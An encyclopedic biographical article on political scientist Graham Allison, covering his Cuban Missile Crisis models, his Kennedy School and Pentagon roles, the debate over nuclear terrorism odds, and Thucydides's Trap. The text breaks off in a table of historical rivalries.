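# Graham Allison: from "Essence of Decision" to the Belfer Center and artificial intelligence

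## Harvard, the Cuban Missile Crisis and "Essence of Decision"

Graham Allison (born March 23, 1940, in Charlotte, North Carolina) is an American political scientist and the Douglas Dillon Professor of Government at Harvard's Kennedy School. He became known for *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis that changed how political scientists explain what governments do. His later work covers nuclear weapons security, the risk of war between the United States and China and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

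| Years | Post or work |
|---|---|
| 1968–1972 | Rises from assistant professor to full professor in Harvard's government department |
| 1971 | Publishes *Essence of Decision* |
| 1977–1989 | Dean of the Kennedy School |
| 1993–1994 | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy and Plans in the Clinton administration |
| 1995–2017 | Director of the Belfer Center, the Kennedy School's center for science and international affairs |
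| 1999 | Rewrites *Essence of Decision* with Philip Zelikow |
| 2017 | Publishes *Destined for War*, on the United States and China |
| 2023 | Writes "The Path to AI Arms Control" with Henry Kissinger |

### Training

Allison spent two years at Davidson College in North Carolina before transferring to Harvard, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 1962. He then studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford; the Association of Marshall Scholars' *Graham Allison* lists him in the scholarship's class of 1962. He told The Harvard Gazette (2023) that, back at Harvard in 1965, he enrolled in Gov 180, Kissinger's course on the principles of international relations. McGeorge Bundy had taught the course before Kissinger and went on to become President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, one of the officials whose conduct Allison would try to explain. The Harvard Crimson (2023) lists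 Allison as one of Kissinger's doctoral students.

The book owes at least as much to a study group on bureaucracy and policy at Harvard's Institute of Politics. The historian Ernest May chaired the group, and Allison was its rapporteur. Its members wanted to know why government policies so often turn out differently from what any leader intended. Harvard accepted Allison's dissertation in January 1968. That August the RAND Corporation, the defense research institute where he was a consultant, circulated *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), an abstract of the dissertation that he had prepared for a political science conference. A journal article with the same title followed in 1969, and the book in 1971.

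### October 1962 and nuclear deterrence

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of October 16. For most of a week Kennedy secretly debated how to respond with some fifteen advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExCom. On October 22 he told the public about the missiles, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade of military shipments to the island. His administration called it a "quarantine" to avoid the legal difficulties of a blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy pledged publicly not to invade Cuba and promised privately to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He put the odds of disaster during the crisis at "between 1 out of 3 and even".

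Both sides had been relying on nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain. In its strongest form this becomes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such a balance is safe only if each side would have enough weapons left after a first strike to hit back. If both arsenals are vulnerable, each side has a reason to fire first and disarm the other, even when the arsenals are equal in size. The same reasoning underlies much of arms control, the agreed or tacit limits that rivals place on weapons to make war less likely or less destructive.

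Schelling's calculation works only if a government weighs costs and benefits as a careful individual would. Allison thanked Schelling for criticism of the article but used him as a leading example of the thinking he wanted to question.

### The three models

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) argued that foreign policy analysts work with "conceptual lenses" that they seldom notice. A lens determines which questions an analyst asks and which evidence seems relevant. Most analysts, from diplomatic historians to nuclear strategists, share one lens, the rational actor model (Model I). Allison added two others, the organizational model (Model II) and the governmental politics model (Model III), also called bureaucratic politics.

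| Model | What the analyst explains | Pattern of inference | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor (Model I) | A choice by the nation | The nation acted, so it had a goal that the act served best | Goals, options, costs and benefits |
| Organizational (Model II) | An output of large organizations | The organizations acted, so they already had routines for acting in much that way | Standing procedures, existing plans, budgets, divisions of labor |
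| Governmental politics (Model III) | An outcome of bargaining | The nation acted, so officials pulled and hauled until this act emerged | Who took part, from which post, with what stakes and how much power |

Allison illustrated the difference with a chess game that an observer sees only as moves on a screen. The observer would first assume that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the pattern might suggest a loose alliance of semi-independent organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or it might suggest several players with different aims who bargain over every move. In that case, black could give up a knight and gain nothing except that one rook becomes the chief guardian of the palace.

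The organizational model rests on work by Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert on how firms behave. A large organization can coordinate thousands of people only by rehearsing a limited number of "programs" in advance. Leaders can choose among these programs and make small changes to them, but they can rarely get a new one in a crisis. Chinese leaders could decide to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they already had an army to send, and that army then fought according to its own routines. Allison's rule of thumb was that the best explanation of what an organization does at time *t* is what it was doing at *t* − 1.

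For the governmental politics model, Allison drew mainly on Richard Neustadt's work on the presidency. In this model, officials share power and disagree, for respectable reasons, about what the country should do. An official's post shapes what he sees: "where you stand depends on where you sit", an aphorism Allison tentatively credited to Don K. Price. Personality, skill and old commitments also matter. Established procedures, which Allison called action-channels, determine who takes part in the argument and when. The result may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen, or a muddle.

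### Why a blockade?

Allison applied each model to the same decision. The rational-actor model explains the blockade as the only real option the United States had, because each alternative had serious flaws. Doing nothing would mean accepting a doubling of Soviet missile capability and would expose the president's warnings as empty. Diplomacy would give the Soviets time to finish the sites, and a summit would invite demands for American concessions, because the American missiles in Turkey were an obvious comparison. A secret offer to Fidel Castro was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the weapons. An invasion would pit American soldiers against 20,000 Soviets and probably bring a Soviet move against Berlin. An air strike might miss some missiles and would certainly kill Russians. The blockade showed resolve without killing anyone at the outset, left Khrushchev the next move, and put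 any clash in the Caribbean, where American forces were strongest.

Allison's organizational account begins with who drew up the list of options, which that explanation takes as given. Most of the ExCom, Kennedy included, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead worked from an existing contingency plan for large-scale action against Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo. American manuals classified the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so planners assumed that the missiles might be moved before the bombs fell. On October 21 the head of Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that he could promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness. In the second week of the crisis somebody finally checked and found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six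 days. By the time the surgical strike returned to the list of options, Kennedy had already chosen the blockade, in part because the manuals classified the missiles as mobile.

The governmental politics account starts with the congressional elections, then weeks away. Republicans had declared Cuba the dominant issue of the campaign. Kennedy had assured the public that there were no offensive missiles on the island and promised to act if any appeared. Khrushchev had privately assured him that he would do nothing to make this political problem worse. So when the photographs arrived, Kennedy's reaction was personal ("He can't do that to *me*!"), and inaction was out of the question before any strategist had spoken. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at first argued for inaction because "a missile is a missile" wherever it is based, but he turned to the blockade when he saw that Kennedy would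 insist on a strong response. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and counsel, also backed the blockade. The air strike's supporters included the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA director, John McCone, with whom the president was less at ease. Allison thought that the blockade won through a coincidence of such factors, and that Kennedy might have chosen the air strike if any one of them had been missing.

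These accounts are partly compatible. The blockade could have been a sensible choice even if it prevailed because of a bad estimate and a lopsided argument. The accounts differ about what would have changed the outcome. For the rational-actor analyst, it would have taken a different balance of costs and benefits. For the organizational analyst, a correct manual would have been enough, and for the student of governmental politics, perhaps a different attorney general would have been.

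### The U-2 flight that came late

The date of the discovery is harder to explain with the rational actor model. On September 19 the heads of the intelligence agencies formally concluded that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, although American agencies already had several clues to the contrary. Two Soviet ships with unusually large hatches had arrived riding high in the water, which implied a bulky but light cargo. Castro's private pilot had boasted over drinks about atomic weapons. An agent had seen the rear of a strategic missile on September 12, but such reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. The committee that controlled reconnaissance flights did not order a U-2 over western Cuba until October 4, and the successful flight took place ten days later.

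No plausible national purpose explains the ten-day delay. In his organizational explanation, Allison attributed it to a quarrel over jurisdiction. The CIA ran U-2 flights and had the better-equipped aircraft, but the Defense Department argued that a pilot the Soviets might shoot down should be in uniform. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. Under the compromise, Air Force pilots flew the CIA's planes, but first they had to train on them. Allison also reported speculation that an earlier Air Force attempt, on October 9, had failed when the engine lost power.

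Politics explains some of the earlier delay. McCone told Kennedy of his suspicions on August 22 but got a cold reception. A U-2 was lost over China on September 9, and the next day the committee decided to keep the planes away from western Cuba, while the administration was publicly denying that there was anything to find there. The delay mattered because Kennedy himself doubted he would have chosen as prudently if the photographs had come a week later.

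Soviet behavior was also puzzling. Moscow went to great lengths to ship the missiles in secret, but its crews then built the sites without camouflage. In the book, Allison attributed this to routine. The units that built missile sites in the Soviet Union had never needed to hide them from the air, and they built the Cuban sites the same way.

### The models as forecasts

Allison wanted the models to predict as well as explain, and some of his predictions from the late 1960s can now be checked. Analysts who reasoned in Model I terms expected Washington and Moscow to agree not to deploy missile defenses. Allison thought a viable agreement much less likely from an organizational standpoint, because it would force the Soviets to dismantle a strong existing organization, their national air defense command. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, so his prediction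 appears to have been wrong, although the treaty let the Soviets keep the defenses they had already built around Moscow. That exception fits a second prediction in the same passage, drawn from Model III, that agreements are easier to reach when they spare the power bases of major players.

He did worse on Vietnam. In August 1968 he wrote that North Vietnam would surrender after a change of leaders or of effective power in Hanoi, because men who have staked their careers on a war rarely conclude that it is lost. North Vietnam instead won the war in 1975. His observation about careers may still be right, but it arguably describes Washington better than Hanoi, since American withdrawal began only after Lyndon Johnson had left office.

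Allison's models provide warnings about nuclear war more than forecasts. A strategist like Schelling asks whether any rational government would attack. Allison added questions about who can physically launch a missile, what an alert sets in motion, and whether an official could solve his own problem by starting a war. In 1914 Russia's tsar could order only full mobilization or none, because his army had no workable plan for partial mobilization. Admiral Yamamoto expected Japan to lose a long war with the United States, but Japan attacked anyway. None of this refutes deterrence, but it does mean that the logic of mutual assured destruction cannot guarantee peace by itself. This conclusion runs through Allison's later work on nuclear weapons.

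### Objections

The political scientist Stephen Krasner published the best-known early attack, *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)*, in 1972. He argued that Allison's alternative models obscure the power of the president, who appoints the senior officials, decides whose advice to hear, and can overrule an agency on any matter to which he gives his attention. If officials bargain, they do so under conditions the president has set, and the outcome largely reflects his values. Krasner also argued that the models undermine accountability. Voters can hold a president responsible for his choices, but if policy is the output of routines and bargains, nobody has chosen it, elections lose much of their purpose, and leaders gain a ready excuse for failure.

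Allison's own account gives Krasner a good deal of support. The coalition for the blockade prevailed largely because it included the advisers Kennedy trusted most, so the outcome depended heavily on Kennedy himself. Krasner's argument is weaker on matters that escaped the president's attention. Kennedy did not choose the ten-day delay, and he did not know that the Air Force's estimate was wrong. Krasner's moral objection, that the theory is awkward for democratic accountability, does not show that the theory is false.

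A more technical critique came twenty years later. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, called the work a landmark (Hammond reckoned that he alone had been responsible for the sale of several hundred copies to students) and then took its logic apart. They sorted models of policymaking by four assumptions:

- whether there is one decision-maker or many
- whether the decision-makers share goals
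- whether they are perfectly rational
- whether they have complete information

The rational actor model assumes a single, perfectly rational actor with complete information. Bendor and Hammond considered this much too simple, since uncertainty about an opponent's motives and capabilities is central to international politics. Allison had refuted a weak version of the model. A stronger version, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev each guess at what the other knows and wants, might explain some of what Allison attributed to routine or bargaining.

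The other two models are hard to tell apart. The organizational model seems to be about people of limited rationality following simple rules, but Allison also wrote of rival agencies and conflicting goals. The governmental politics model seems to be about shrewd bargainers, but he also described many misunderstandings and oversights. Both models can therefore describe many imperfectly rational actors who want different things. If so, an analyst cannot say which of the two a piece of evidence supports. The U-2 delay, for example, involved a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force that was both a dispute over organizational territory and a bargain. Bendor and Hammond added that many of Allison's propositions follow only loosely from his assumptions, and that several key ones in the organizational model are wrong on logical grounds.

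These faults are serious in a theory but less so in a set of questions. Allison had described his three accounts of the blockade as meant more to generate hypotheses than to test them. He had also picked a case that should have favored the rational actor model, a decision by a small group under the threat of annihilation, so that anything he found there with the other models would be significant. This defense supports the claim that routines and bargaining matter, but not any claim about how much they matter.

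Historians, by contrast, criticized Allison's evidence. He had relied on the public record, memoirs by Kennedy's aides and interviews with participants, many of whom had reason to protect the dead president and his brother. Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the release of the tapes in the 1980s and 1990s let historians compare these recollections with what was said. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded that Robert Kennedy had been among the more consistent hawks in the recorded discussions, which is hard to reconcile with his role as the conscience of the group favoring a blockade. The recordings also show the president on October 27 pressing for a trade of the Turkish missiles against the advice of most of the men around him. That is closer to Krasner's account of presidential power than to one in which a coalition determined the outcome.

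### The 1999 edition

Allison rewrote the book with Philip Zelikow, who had edited transcripts of the recordings with Ernest May. The new edition drew on the recordings and on Soviet material that became available after the Cold War. Later evidence confirmed Allison's 1971 inference that Kennedy had made a private deal over the missiles in Turkey. Allison and Zelikow expanded the rational actor model to include the beliefs and aims of particular leaders, renamed the organizational process model "organizational behavior", and added material on organizational culture and on how small groups reach decisions.

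The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the new edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He granted the book's influence but contended that the revision neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original's conceptual problems. The revision did improve the evidence, and its richer rational actor model partly answers the charge that Allison had set up a weak opponent. The overlap between the organizational and governmental politics models is harder to fix, because new documents and a new name do not settle which assumptions belong to which model. Allison had also written in 1969 that a proper synthesis would need a typology showing which kinds of decisions suit which model, but thirty years later readers still had to judge that case by case.

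## The Kennedy School, the Pentagon and the Belfer Center

By the time the revised *Essence of Decision* appeared, Allison had spent most of two decades running organizations as well as studying them. He became dean of the Kennedy School in 1977, at age 37. His official Belfer Center biography calls him "Founding Dean", although three men had held the job before him.

### What Allison founded

The school dates from 1936, when the glove manufacturer and former congressman Lucius Littauer gave Harvard $2 million for a Graduate School of Public Administration. For decades it was small and borrowed most of its teachers. According to the Kennedy School's timeline, the first 12 professors all held appointments elsewhere at Harvard, and in 1970 only 11 of 88 faculty members belonged to the school alone. Harvard renamed it after Kennedy in 1966. Three years later the school admitted 21 students to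 a new two-year degree, the Master in Public Policy.

The plan for a larger school also predated Allison's deanship. Derek Bok, Harvard's president, wanted to do for government what the law and business schools had done for their professions. Allison, then associate dean, at first turned Bok down, partly because of the school's finances. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1986 that the school was losing $200,000 a year when he took over. Harvard normally expects each school to raise its own money, but it covered this deficit while Bok and Allison looked for donors. Allison raised about $50 million in his first eight years. The school moved into its own building in 1978, began courses for senior officials, started a program to produce teaching cases, and had eight research centers by 1986.

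"Founding dean" is a reasonable description of Allison because he put the school on a secure footing, though he did not create the institution or its main degree. *Harvard Kennedy School Unveils Plaza Dedicated to Former Dean Graham T. Allison* (Herszenhorn, 2022) reports that Douglas Elmendorf, a later dean, worded it more carefully at a ceremony, calling Allison the founding dean of the "modern" Kennedy School.

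How much the school grew depends on what one counts. The official biography says that "a small, undefined program" grew twenty-fold, but doesn't specify what was measured. Another common figure is growth of 400 percent in size and 700 percent in endowment. Enrollment rose from 143 in 1971 to 612 in 1981 and 770 in 1992. This slightly more than fivefold rise roughly matches the 400 percent figure, although the period starts before Allison's deanship and ends after it. The twenty-fold figure may refer to money. It cannot refer to students, because the school would have had to start with about 40, fewer than it had in 1946.

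Kendall, in *Harvard Goes From Bundy To Allison*, described the risk that the Kennedy School would train another confident eastern elite like the one that had led the country into Vietnam. Allison acknowledged the danger, which he called the "best and the brightest syndrome". Charles Peters, editor of the *Washington Monthly*, complained that students learned how to get elected instead of what government was trying to achieve. Of the school's 1985 graduates, 40 percent went into government and 31 percent into the private sector.

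### Advising Weinberger

While still dean, Allison was a special adviser to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger during President Ronald Reagan's second term. In 1985 he joined the Defense Policy Board, the secretary's panel of outside experts. Weinberger awarded him the Pentagon's Distinguished Public Service Medal.

His published work from those years was about how a nuclear war might start. In *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), which he edited with Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, hawks fear that weakness will invite an attack and doves fear that threats will provoke one. Owls fear that leaders will lose control through accident, confusion or rigid military routine, a concern that comes directly from Allison's organizational model. The book ends with 51 "do's and don'ts" for avoiding nuclear war.

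### Seven months at the Pentagon

Allison served as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy and Plans from August 6, 1993, to March 15, 1994. His main task was to coordinate policy toward Russia and the other former Soviet states.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left long-range strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and shorter-range tactical weapons in many more places. Ukraine alone inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers, according to Polskie Radio. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney warned that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go astray.

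Congress responded that month with the Nunn-Lugar program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and also called Cooperative Threat Reduction. It used Pentagon money to help the successor states move and store warheads safely and to destroy missiles, bombers and silos. Harvard researchers had helped make the case for it. Ashton Carter, who directed the Kennedy School's Center for Science and International Affairs, had studied the danger in 1991 and briefed the senators. He then oversaw the program as another of Clinton's assistant secretaries.

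Ukraine was the hardest case. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear arms. But many Ukrainian politicians first wanted compensation and protection against Russia. A Russian-Ukrainian summit at Massandra in Crimea failed in September 1993, a month after Allison took office, and the United States then became a full party to the talks.

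Clinton and the presidents of Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement on January 14, 1994. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, Ukraine committed to full disarmament in exchange for economic support and security assurances. As part of the exchange, Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's power reactors to compensate it for the uranium in the warheads.

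### Who removed the warheads?

According to his official biography, Allison's work "resulted in" the safe return of more than 12,000 tactical weapons and the "complete elimination" of more than 4,000 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The first claim does not fit the dates. Pifer (2011) recounts in *The Trilateral Process* that Moscow brought all the tactical warheads back to Russia in the first half of 1992, more than a year before Allison's appointment. Nunn-Lugar probably had little to do with their return either, since Washington had spent hardly any of the program's money by then.

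Allison has a better claim to credit for the removal of the strategic warheads. Many were still outside Russia when he arrived, and the Trilateral Statement came in his sixth month. But he was one of several senior officials working on the problem, and others carried out the agreement. Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which set out the security assurances, in December 1994. By the Belfer Center's own account, the last warheads reached Russia in 1996, two years after he left. "Elimination" is also a loose word, because the warheads were first moved to Russia.

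The totals are uncertain too. Allison (2018), in an article with the same title as his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, put the number of strategic weapons in the three countries at 3,200 and the number of tactical weapons across 14 of the 15 successor states at 22,000. The tactical figures may be compatible if the larger one includes weapons already in Russia, but the two strategic figures are harder to reconcile.

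The agreement achieved Washington's main goal, which was to have only one nuclear power succeed the Soviet Union, and Allison wrote in 2018 that nobody had found a single loose nuclear weapon. However, the agreement did not protect Ukraine. Russia had promised in Budapest to respect the country's borders, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) discussed whether Ukraine's disarmament had been a mistake, as many people were then asking.

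### The Belfer Center

Allison returned to Harvard and in 1995 became director of Carter's old center, which Harvard renamed the Belfer Center in 1997. He ran it until 2017, when Carter succeeded him. The center specialized in research that officials could use, and its researchers often moved in and out of government. It studied subjects ranging from energy to the rivalry between the United States and China, but nuclear security was closest to Allison's Pentagon work.

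*Avoiding Nuclear Anarchy* (1996), which Allison wrote with Owen Coté, Richard Falkenrath and Steven Miller, addressed what Nunn-Lugar had left undone. The warheads were returning to Russia, but the country also had large stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. The Soviet system for guarding them had relied on closed borders and obedient, decently paid staff, and both were gone. Theft by insiders was now the greatest danger, and the book urged Washington to spend much more on preventing it. In 1995 Allison had warned that, without a determined program, there was "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out, but none occurred.

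Later work at the center was more systematic. Its Project on Managing the Atom tracked security at nuclear sites around the world. Matthew Bunn, one of the project's leading researchers, built a mathematical model of the risk of nuclear terrorism. With plausible inputs, the model gave a 29 percent chance of an attack over ten years. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) were still asking whether security was heading for "continuous improvement or dangerous decline".

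### The argument of "Nuclear Terrorism"

Allison's *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe* (2004) brought this research to a general audience. It argued that an attack was inevitable on the current path, but that governments could prevent it at a reasonable cost.

An attack has three main stages. Terrorists must first get fissile material, which they cannot make themselves because enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes an industrial plant. They must then build a bomb. The simplest design is a gun-type device, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Finally, they must get the bomb to the target.

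Allison considers only the first stage a serious barrier. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) cited an experiment in which the American weapons laboratories, at the request of then-Senator Joe Biden, legally built a gun-type device from commercially available parts. He pointed to cocaine smuggling as evidence that a bomb could be delivered. About 275 metric tons of cocaine a year reached Mexico on the way to the United States, and the authorities seized about 36.

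His proposed policy, the "three no's", therefore concentrates on the material:

- **No loose nukes:** lock up every weapon and all fissile material to the highest standard.
- **No new nascent nukes:** let no more countries build plants that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium for weapons.
- **No new nuclear weapons states:** stop the spread of the bomb beyond the countries that already have it.

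Critics asked how an event could be both inevitable and preventable. Allison borrowed his answer from the investor Warren Buffett, whose insurance companies refused to cover nuclear terrorism. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. If the annual risk falls to 1 percent, that chance rises to 60.5 percent. On this reasoning, an attack is inevitable if the annual risk stays high for long enough, but preventable because policy can lower that risk. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the annual risk is 10 percent, 1 percent or far less.

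Early readers of the manuscript told Allison that people in Washington would want to know the current odds, so he added a forecast. He wrote that without new preventive measures, a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade was "more likely than not", which implies a risk of about 7 percent a year. His 2018 version of the forecast is broader. It covers an explosion "somewhere in the world", whereas the sentence critics quote from the book is about an attack on America.

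William Perry, the former defense secretary, thought Allison's estimate was too low. Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, put the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. Senator Lugar surveyed security experts, whose average estimate was 29 percent over ten years.

### Mueller's twenty steps

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thought these estimates wildly inflated. He argued this in a 2008 conference paper and then at length in a book. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) divides the most plausible plot, a bomb made from stolen uranium, into 20 tasks and argues that failure at any of them would end the plot. The plotters must bribe insiders who then keep quiet, cross borders during a manhunt, equip a machine shop, recruit skilled technicians who never have second thoughts, build a device they cannot test,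 and smuggle an object weighing a ton or more into the target country.

If the steps are independent and the chance of success at each is *p*, the chance of completing all 20 is *p*²⁰. Mueller tried two values for *p*: one-half, which he considered very generous to the terrorists, and one-third. The last two rows show the results under easier assumptions.

| Chance at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
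|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 3.7% | 1 in 59,049 | 1 in about 3.5 billion |
| One-half | 12.5% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

These odds are for one attempt, while Allison's forecast covers everyone who might try in a decade. Mueller allowed for multiple attempts, calculating that if each step had a one-half chance of success, the chance that any of a hundred attempts would succeed would still be below one in 10,000.

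The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the steps as independent. A group with money, discipline and a safe haven would be more likely than others to succeed at nearly every step. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a one-third chance at each step and the remaining group has a 90 percent chance. The average chance of completing every step is then about 1 in 800, some four million times Mueller's lower figure. Mueller acknowledged that his steps overlapped somewhat and replied that even a thousandfold correction would leave odds of 1 in 3.5 million, but the correction may need to be larger than that.

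Mueller's evidence is stronger on whether any such group has existed. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, he cited a recovered al-Qaeda computer that showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for all unconventional weapons research. Known thefts of highly enriched uranium totaled less than 16 pounds, while a crude bomb requires more than 100. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, probably came closest to being such a group. It had about $1 billion and wanted nuclear weapons, but it never built one.

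### Allison's replies

Allison answered the conference paper in 2009. He argued that Mueller had misunderstood risk assessment, because plotters would complete some steps before trying to acquire any material, so those steps should count as certain. This is a poor objection, because an early step can still fail, and most groups may never get past it. His other points were better. He argued that some steps were unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumed that a theft would set off a manhunt, yet in 18 documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the material missing before the police seized it.

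Allison argued more broadly that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences. He estimated that a noon explosion in midtown Manhattan would kill half a million people, and concluded that the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance hardly mattered for policy. A 1 percent chance means 5,000 expected deaths, which would justify a large effort. At Mueller's estimate of one in a million, the expected toll is less than one. The size of the catastrophe therefore cannot settle the dispute, because Mueller's estimate is far below 1 percent.

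Allison bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would take place before the end of 2014. He was happy to lose, but he denied that this proved him wrong, since a single toss that comes up tails is very weak evidence against a coin having a 51 percent chance of landing heads.

He then asked whether the world had beaten the odds or changed them. A good deal of evidence suggested that it had changed them. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material had fallen from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Operators had closed or converted more than 50 civilian reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Ukraine had given up enough material for 15 bombs by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea, and American forces had killed or captured much of al-Qaeda's leadership. He weighed this against North Korea's six nuclear tests, Pakistan's growing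 arsenal of small battlefield weapons, and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia after 2014. He thought the world had done fairly well on the first of his "three no's" and less well on the other two.

Mueller had complained that the words "on the current path" gave Allison an excuse in advance, because any decade without an attack could be taken as proof that the path had changed. Allison did not use this excuse, but judged that the gains and losses roughly canceled out and stood by his 2004 estimate. He also forecast a chance of 51 percent or more of an attack before the end of 2024, but none occurred in that decade either.

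If Allison's odds for each decade were right, two decades without an attack would happen about 24 percent of the time, so the record does not refute him. But that record would be about four times as likely if an attack were almost impossible, so it favors that view. Allison himself gave another reason for doubt. He suggested that no attack on the scale of September 11 had followed because terrorists had the motive, means and opportunity but lacked organizational capability. Mueller had been arguing something very similar. Allison also admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

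Mueller and Allison largely agreed on the policy that mattered most to Allison. Mueller supported Nunn-Lugar as a worthwhile and fairly cheap way to secure Russian material. He objected to policies that fear of the bomb might be used to justify, above all the Iraq War, which he called an antiproliferation war and which had killed well over 100,000 people. Allison also thought the invasion a disastrous mistake, but he denied that nuclear fears had played any significant part in President George W. Bush's decision. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's public case, since Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defense secretary, had called weapons of mass destruction the "core reason" for the war.

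## "Destined for War" and the risk of conflict between the United States and China

Allison published *Destined for War* in 2017, his last year as director of the Belfer Center. The book is about Thucydides's Trap, his name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He thinks the United States and China are in this position, and that on their current course war is much more likely than most people recognize. He also thinks they can avoid it.

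### The history of the phrase

Thucydides was an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. In his best-known sentence, he says that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war "inevitable".

The novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a "Thucydidean trap" in a lecture at the U.S. Naval War College in April 1980. He compared the Cold War with the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, which had fallen out after defeating Persia together. Wouk's trap was the old habit of settling such rivalries by force, which nuclear weapons had made potentially suicidal. It did not depend on one side rising and the other declining.

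Allison (2020), in *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, wrote that he had coined "Thucydides's Trap" a decade earlier. Wouk had used the phrase before him, but Allison gave it its current meaning. Popik, in *Thucydides Trap*, quotes a January 2011 New York Times article that credited Allison with the phrase. Allison used it in the Financial Times in August 2012 and developed it in *The Thucydides Trap*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* in September 2015, the week President Barack Obama received Xi Jinping in Washington. The book followed two years later.

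Allison calls his method applied history, the deliberate use of past cases to clarify a present policy choice. In 2016 he and the historian Niall Ferguson published a manifesto for it, urging the next president to appoint a council of historical advisers modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers. While most historians start with a past event and try to explain it, applied historians start with a current problem and look for precedents, so they risk finding only the ones that suit them. To guard against this, Ernest May, who had chaired the study group behind *Essence of Decision*, taught students to draw a line down a page and list at least half a dozen similarities on one side and as many differences on the other.

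### How a rivalry becomes a war

In Allison's account, a rising power becomes more confident, remembers old injustices and wants arrangements revised to reflect its new strength. The ruling power grows afraid and considers its rival ungrateful, since the rival prospered under those arrangements. Each side strengthens its alliances, which gives smaller states the means to drag it into a fight. When Corinth and Corcyra fought, Sparta felt it had to support Corinth, and Athens then backed Corcyra. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had a similar effect in 1914. Allison claims that such events are manageable in ordinary times but much less so during a rapid shift in power.

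Good intentions may not prevent war. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, the British Foreign Office's leading expert on Germany, advised that a German navy strong enough to rule the seas would threaten Britain regardless of Germany's intentions. Three years later Kaiser Wilhelm II told Theodore Roosevelt that war with Britain was unthinkable because he adored England. But the Kaiser refused to slow his naval program, and the two countries were at war by 1914.

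Allison later grouped the causes under material reality, psychology and politics. The last resembles his governmental politics model. Officials competing for power learn never to let a serious rival appear tougher on national security, so leaders on both sides have personal reasons to be less flexible than their countries' interests require.

China fits the first part of this description well. Its economy grew from 10 percent of the size of America's in 1980 to 101 percent in 2014, measured by purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences. At market exchange rates, it grew from 7 percent to 60 percent.

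### The sixteen rivalries

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 rivalries since the late 15th century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | **No war** |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Hapsburg-Valois Wars |
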